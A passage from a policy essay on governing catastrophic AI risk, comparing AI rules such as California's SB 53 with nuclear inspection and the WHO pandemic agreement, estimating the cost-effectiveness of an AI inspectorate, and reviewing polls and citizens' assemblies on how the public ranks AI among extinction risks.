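The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, shows how little governments may accept even after a disaster. Covid-19 had killed millions, yet the talks took more than three years. Countries agreed to improve prevention and to share vaccines and medicines more fairly. They postponed the most disputed part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. The agreement could not open for signature without the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to come into force. The United States stayed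 out. The agreement gives the organization no power to inspect a laboratory or to order a country to do anything.

The International Health Regulations already require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency, whereas SB 53 usually gives AI companies 15 days to report a safety incident. But a deadline is only useful if officials obey it. In January 2020, Chinese authorities held back the genome of the new coronavirus for more than a week after laboratories decoded it. An AI company that feared a lawsuit or a fall in its share price would also have a reason to delay.

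| | Nuclear inspection | Pandemic agreement | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes, once in force | Not specified |
| Outside checks | Inspectors visit sites | None | Independent experts, with powers not yet defined |
| Main gap | Existing arsenals | Sharing of pathogens, and enforcement | Thresholds, verification and penalties |

### Rivalry, large companies and other uses of the money

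Many observers doubt that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, will agree to anything substantial. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports Britain's attempt to lead but argues that the attempt needs the support of both countries. China has strongly supported a global framework. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States was the only country to push back, and that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

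Shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that there would be little agreement on AI. Their prediction was mostly right, although the summit did produce an "incident line" for AI emergencies. García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither government intends to slow down.

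The incident line may still be worth having. Chatham House had recommended such diplomatic back channels in March, comparing them to the "red phones" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and later signed several treaties limiting their weapons while they remained enemies, so rivalry does not rule out agreement. But those treaties covered missiles and bombers, which each side could count from satellites and later by visiting the other's bases. Rivalry would be a weaker objection to an AI agreement if American and Chinese inspectors could reliably check each other's AI projects.

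Other countries also have some influence without an agreement. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers its models in Europe, so American companies have a reason to comply even if their own government opposes international rules. The rules give Europe much less control over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, and the Hugging Face hack began in a company's own tests.

Another objection, that safety rules help large companies by burdening their competitors, mostly doesn't apply to SB 53. A developer with revenue below $500 million has only to publish basic facts about its frontier models, report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. The objection would apply much more strongly to a licence for training large models or a costly audit before every release. Exempting small companies from the other rules does leave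 a gap, however. California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that it might then need another law. A fixed computing threshold leaves a similar gap, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. SB 53 therefore requires a yearly review of its definitions.

Critics such as Lazar and colleagues would prioritise dangers that are already doing harm. Disclosure laws take little money from other causes, because companies bear most of the cost and New York will charge large developers for its oversight. International inspections or government testing would need public funds. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into advanced AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Some of that money could have paid for vaccines.

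Whether such spending is worthwhile depends on the probabilities in the rankings. Suppose an international AI inspectorate cost $50 million a year and cut the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe by one hundredth. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, or about 0.027% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, the tournament's minimum, the inspectorate would prevent about 2,200 expected deaths a year at roughly $23,000 each. Using the AI specialists' estimate of 12%, it would prevent about 12,000 expected deaths a year at roughly $4,000 each. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for around $5,000, so the inspectorate would be a better use of money than nets if the specialists are right, and a much worse use if the superforecasters are. The result depends just as much on the assumed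 reduction of one hundredth, for which nobody has evidence.

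## How the public ranks AI, and proposals to involve it

Even if an AI inspectorate is worth its cost given the specialists' probability estimates, voters would still have to accept paying for it. Pollsters have often asked the public about AI alongside other dangers, and it ranks near the top in some polls and below an asteroid strike in others. Much of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked.

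### What recent polls found

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American adults which of 11 dangers were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and let them choose up to three (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). AI came fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

Chapman University in California instead asks Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, both ahead of climate change. *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), an article on the Japanese website カラパイア, gives the percentages.

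Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether various dangers were major threats to their own country, but did not include AI among the dangers. The insurer AXA surveys experts and the public about future risks. For the 2025 edition, it questioned 23,000 members of the public in 18 countries and 3,600 experts in 57 (Atlas Magazine, 2025). AXA's *Future Risks Report* gives the 2026 ranking.

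| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 American adults | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, pandemic 26%, AI 16% |
| Chapman survey, April 2026 | 1,221 American adults | How afraid they are of each item | World war 58%, AI harming politics 51.9%, AI hurting the economy 49.7%, biological warfare 48.2% |
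| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Whether each is a major threat to their country | False information online 72%, climate change 67%, infectious disease 60% |
| AXA, 2026 | General public in several countries | Which future risks concern them most | Climate change 1st, AI 2nd |

Two AI fears entered Chapman University's top ten in 2026 partly because Americans reported less fear of other things. Both scored below 52.7%, the score of the tenth-ranked fear in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), so neither would have made the list a year earlier with the same score. Fear of corrupt officials, which ranked first in both years, fell from 69.1% to 61.1%.

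Like the World Economic Forum, Chapman lists several AI risks separately. Fear of AI harming politics and the economy ranked above climate change, but Marketplace reports that fears of AI replacing workers and harming personal relationships ranked just below it. None of these fears is about extinction.

Averages also hide large differences between groups. In the YouGov poll, Democrats chose climate change far more often than AI, by 56% to 12%, while Republicans chose AI more often than climate change, by 18% to 12%. Adults under 30 chose AI about as often as a pandemic, at 21% and 20%.

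### How the question changes the order

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction in at least three ways. They have asked for the single most likely cause, let people choose several, or asked how concerned people are about each cause separately. The first row of the table comes from a survey that allowed only one answer, the second from YouGov's 2025 poll, and the third from a 2023 YouGov poll.

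| Format | Nuclear war or weapons | Pandemic | AI | Nuclear figure divided by AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one cause | 42% | 8% | 4% | About 10 |
| Choose up to three | 55% | 26% | 16% | About 3.4 |
| Rate concern about each | 66% | 53% | Between 42% and 52% | 1.3 to 1.6 |

The lists and dates differ, but the question formats alone would produce most of this pattern. Suppose everyone thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI to end humanity. A single-choice question would give nuclear war 100% and AI 0%, whereas separate ratings would put them almost level. Single-choice questions therefore exaggerate small differences in opinion. Separate ratings tend to understate differences, because respondents can say they are concerned about every risk without choosing between them.

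The question format can also change the ranking. Americans chose an asteroid more often than AI as a likely cause of extinction, but when they rated each danger separately, more were concerned about AI. Both answers can be sensible. YouGov's question about likely causes has no time limit, and a large asteroid is a good guess over hundreds of millions of years. People who say they are concerned are probably thinking of their own or their children's lifetimes.

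Polls that ask only about AI find widespread concern, but they don't show how people rank it against other risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, and YouGov found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Some respondents may also say they are concerned because extinction would be terrible, even if they don't think it is likely.

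In a poll for the American magazine *The Argument*, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% expected extinction and named AI. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting AI to cause extinction seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

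Perhaps these voters expect it to happen long after they are dead, or think politicians can do nothing about it. A simpler explanation is that many had never thought about the question and ticked "likely" without meaning much. In that case, the 27% is a poor measure of what the public believes.

A survey can avoid suggesting answers by not giving people a list of risks. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the top three possible causes of human extinction in their own words. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, points out that this approach may pick up threats that people think of unprompted. It would probably miss dangers that people take seriously only when they are mentioned.

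The ranking changes again when people are asked which dangers the government should plan for. In 2022, 30% of people in Britain chose a pandemic as a likely cause of human extinction, but 84% wanted the government to have a contingency plan for one, more than for any other danger (YouGov, 2022). Support for a pandemic plan had risen 11 points since 2016, while the share who thought a pandemic likely to end humanity had barely changed. Covid seems to have persuaded people that pandemics need preparation without persuading them that one would kill everybody. The question about plans is more useful to a government deciding what to spend money on.

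### Whether the public disagrees with experts

Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both ranked AI first among extinction risks, while members of the public surveyed by YouGov ranked it fifth.

However, the public does not seem to consider extinction by AI less likely than the forecasters do. In the survey that ran alongside the tournament, the public's median estimate was between those of the superforecasters and the AI specialists. An earlier American survey described by Rethink Priorities had a median of about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. People who give AI a higher probability than superforecasters do, but still rank it below an asteroid, must also be giving high probabilities to many other risks.

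The public and experts rank AI similarly when asked about risks in general rather than extinction. In AXA's 2026 survey, which asked both groups about the same risks, AI ranked first among experts and second among the public, up from fourth and seventh a year earlier. Leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked AI fifth among risks over ten years, well above infectious diseases. The public's low ranking of AI in extinction polls therefore mostly reflects views about extinction, and is weak evidence of how much people worry about AI in general.

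The remaining disagreement could be partly about how likely each danger is and partly about how bad it would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) separated the two by having 120 AI experts and 400 American voters rate both the likelihood and the impact of 18 risks from AI. A survey that did the same for nuclear war and pandemics would show whether the public ranks AI lower because it seems less likely or less harmful.

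The order also varies between countries. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) found that citizens of Brazil, India, China and South Africa still rank environmental dangers first, while these dangers have gradually slipped down the list in the G7 countries. Most of the detailed polling on AI and extinction comes from the United States and Britain, so claims about "the public" in this debate usually describe only those two rich countries.

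### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Sceptics such as Lazar and colleagues object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this by exposing people to accounts of AI as an existential risk. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), participants became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms.

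This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI and worrying about extinction uses it up. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. A legislature has limited time and a research council has a limited budget, so either could neglect present harms even if every citizen still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same reservation and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

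*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the institutional version step by step. One claim is that talk of extinction brings hype and investment, which distract from real harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could indeed distract from those harms, but talk of extinction may not be what made them prominent.

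Hoes and Gilardi's result covers only risks from AI, so it does not show whether reading about AI makes people worry less about climate change or pandemics. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about AI or something neutral, then ask both groups how much they worry about climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

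Polls give only hints about whether worry about AI displaces worry about climate change. In the countries that the Munich Security Index covers, concern about climate change has been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot have started the fall. The index points to political and economic crises instead. In AXA's survey, AI rose five places in the public's ranking in a year, while climate change stayed first. But a poll that lets people pick only three dangers can make worries seem to compete when they don't, because anyone who has used all three choices must drop one to add AI.

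### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think about a subject after learning about it, whereas polls record what they think before they have learned much. The organisers select members of the public by lot, give them time to hear evidence and debate it, and ask them for recommendations.

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how its members were chosen. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics.

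The 177 volunteers were 2.5% of those invited. They were more likely than the other respondents to have a university education and less likely to be on the political right. The weighting corrected some of this, but it could not correct for interest in AI, which is probably the main difference between people who give up two weekends to discuss it and those who don't.

The members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing rules for discussion. They then chose the issues that mattered most to them and wrote 20 proposals under five headings:

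- The state should create a federal AI office and fund research for the long term.
- Everyone should have access to education about AI, and human contact should remain part of daily life.
- Employers and governments should prepare for changes at work and help people change careers.
- Labels should identify work made by humans, and copyright should be stronger.
- The law should set ethical limits on AI and fight cybercrime.

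None of the headings is about catastrophe, although in the questionnaire beforehand 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Fewer were that concerned about job losses. The members also asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They may have left out catastrophe because they thought ordinary laws would deal with it too, or because the programme led them towards more familiar subjects.

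The main outcome so far is the final report, which EPFL published in February 2026. The university could not commit any government to act on the proposals, and the members could only say they hoped people would receive them well. Assemblies have had more effect when politicians set them up. Ireland's parliament created one that recommended changing the country's abortion law, and a referendum in 2018 changed it.

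An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and repeated the recommendation in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, called on the government to set up the assembly. In Britain, a report promoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly. This would suit AI because the technology changes every few months, and advice from a single assembly could be out of date before a parliament debated it.

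*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that ordinary citizens can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility, but should not be asked to work out what caused a technical failure. That takes specialised knowledge, and giving assembly members the details might spread dangerous information. The 2022 tournament kept pathogens out of its debates to avoid the same risk.

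### Risk registers and honest numbers

A government could also consult the public about its list of national risks. Britain publishes a National Risk Register, which places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Officials and specialists score the risks.

The public can add little to most of the likelihood scores but could help with the impact scores. Each impact score combines deaths, economic losses, environmental damage and disruption of daily life, and no specialist knows the correct weight for each. A consultation could ask people how they would make these trade-offs, and officials could then apply the answers to every risk on the list. This might change AI's rank considerably. For example, if people cared a great deal about keeping human control over important decisions, gradual loss of control would score high even if it caused few deaths.

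Any consultation depends on how the government presents the evidence. It should avoid labels like the Lancet Commission's "malicious AI". A plainer entry would name loss of control, give the superforecasters' and specialists' probabilities separately with their date, and include the caveat that neither group has a track record of forecasting such events.

Numbers alone will not be enough. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction fell sharply after the Forecasting Research Institute showed people the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. A register that printed familiar odds beside its estimates could have just as large an effect, and officials would have to choose which odds to print.

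### How far public priorities should guide policy

That collapse is also the best evidence for the main objection to following public priorities, that people judge unfamiliar, improbable dangers badly. They have no experience of them and may rely on films or recent news. YouGov's list put "robots / artificial intelligence" alongside a zombie apocalypse, which may have led people to answer less carefully. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours considers some popular fears of extinction mistaken, particularly those about asteroids and, to a lesser extent, climate change. 80,000 Hours also gives more weight to problems that others neglect, and a poll of worries does not measure neglect.

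Both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's progress, so defenders of public involvement can reply that experts do not have a good record here either. But poor expert forecasts do not make public ones better. Experts should clearly decide the probability of an asteroid impact, where the evidence is good.

A better reply is that a ranking depends on moral questions as well as probabilities. AI specialists have no special authority to decide whether to count people who are not yet born, or how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes. The people who would bear the risks have a reasonable claim to decide which ones are worth taking, especially when a few companies would collect much of the profit.

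There is also a practical argument for involving the public, since policies that voters reject tend not to last. The public already supports some measures on AI. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans favour independent safety standards for AI companies. Jain found that only 6% put AI among their top two issues, but voters can want a rule without caring much about it. Politicians could therefore overestimate how hard voters would fight for the standards if they looked only at the 86%, or wrongly conclude from the 6% alone that they could safely ignore AI.

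Public opinion on AI may also become a less useful guide if it comes to depend on party loyalty. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the figures are now 61% and 44%. Both groups have seen the same advances in AI, so different evidence is unlikely to explain why only liberals became more worried. Climate change has already split Americans this way, and a government that followed public priorities on it would reverse its policy after every change of power.

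Assemblies reduce this problem by having people of different parties listen to the same evidence, but an assembly on AI alone cannot show how the public ranks AI against other dangers. Its members spend days on one subject and are unlikely to recommend spending the money on another risk instead, for example on vaccines. To learn the public's priorities, a government would have to ask the same assembly to consider AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, give its members the experts' differing estimates of each risk's probability, and have them divide a fixed budget among the four.
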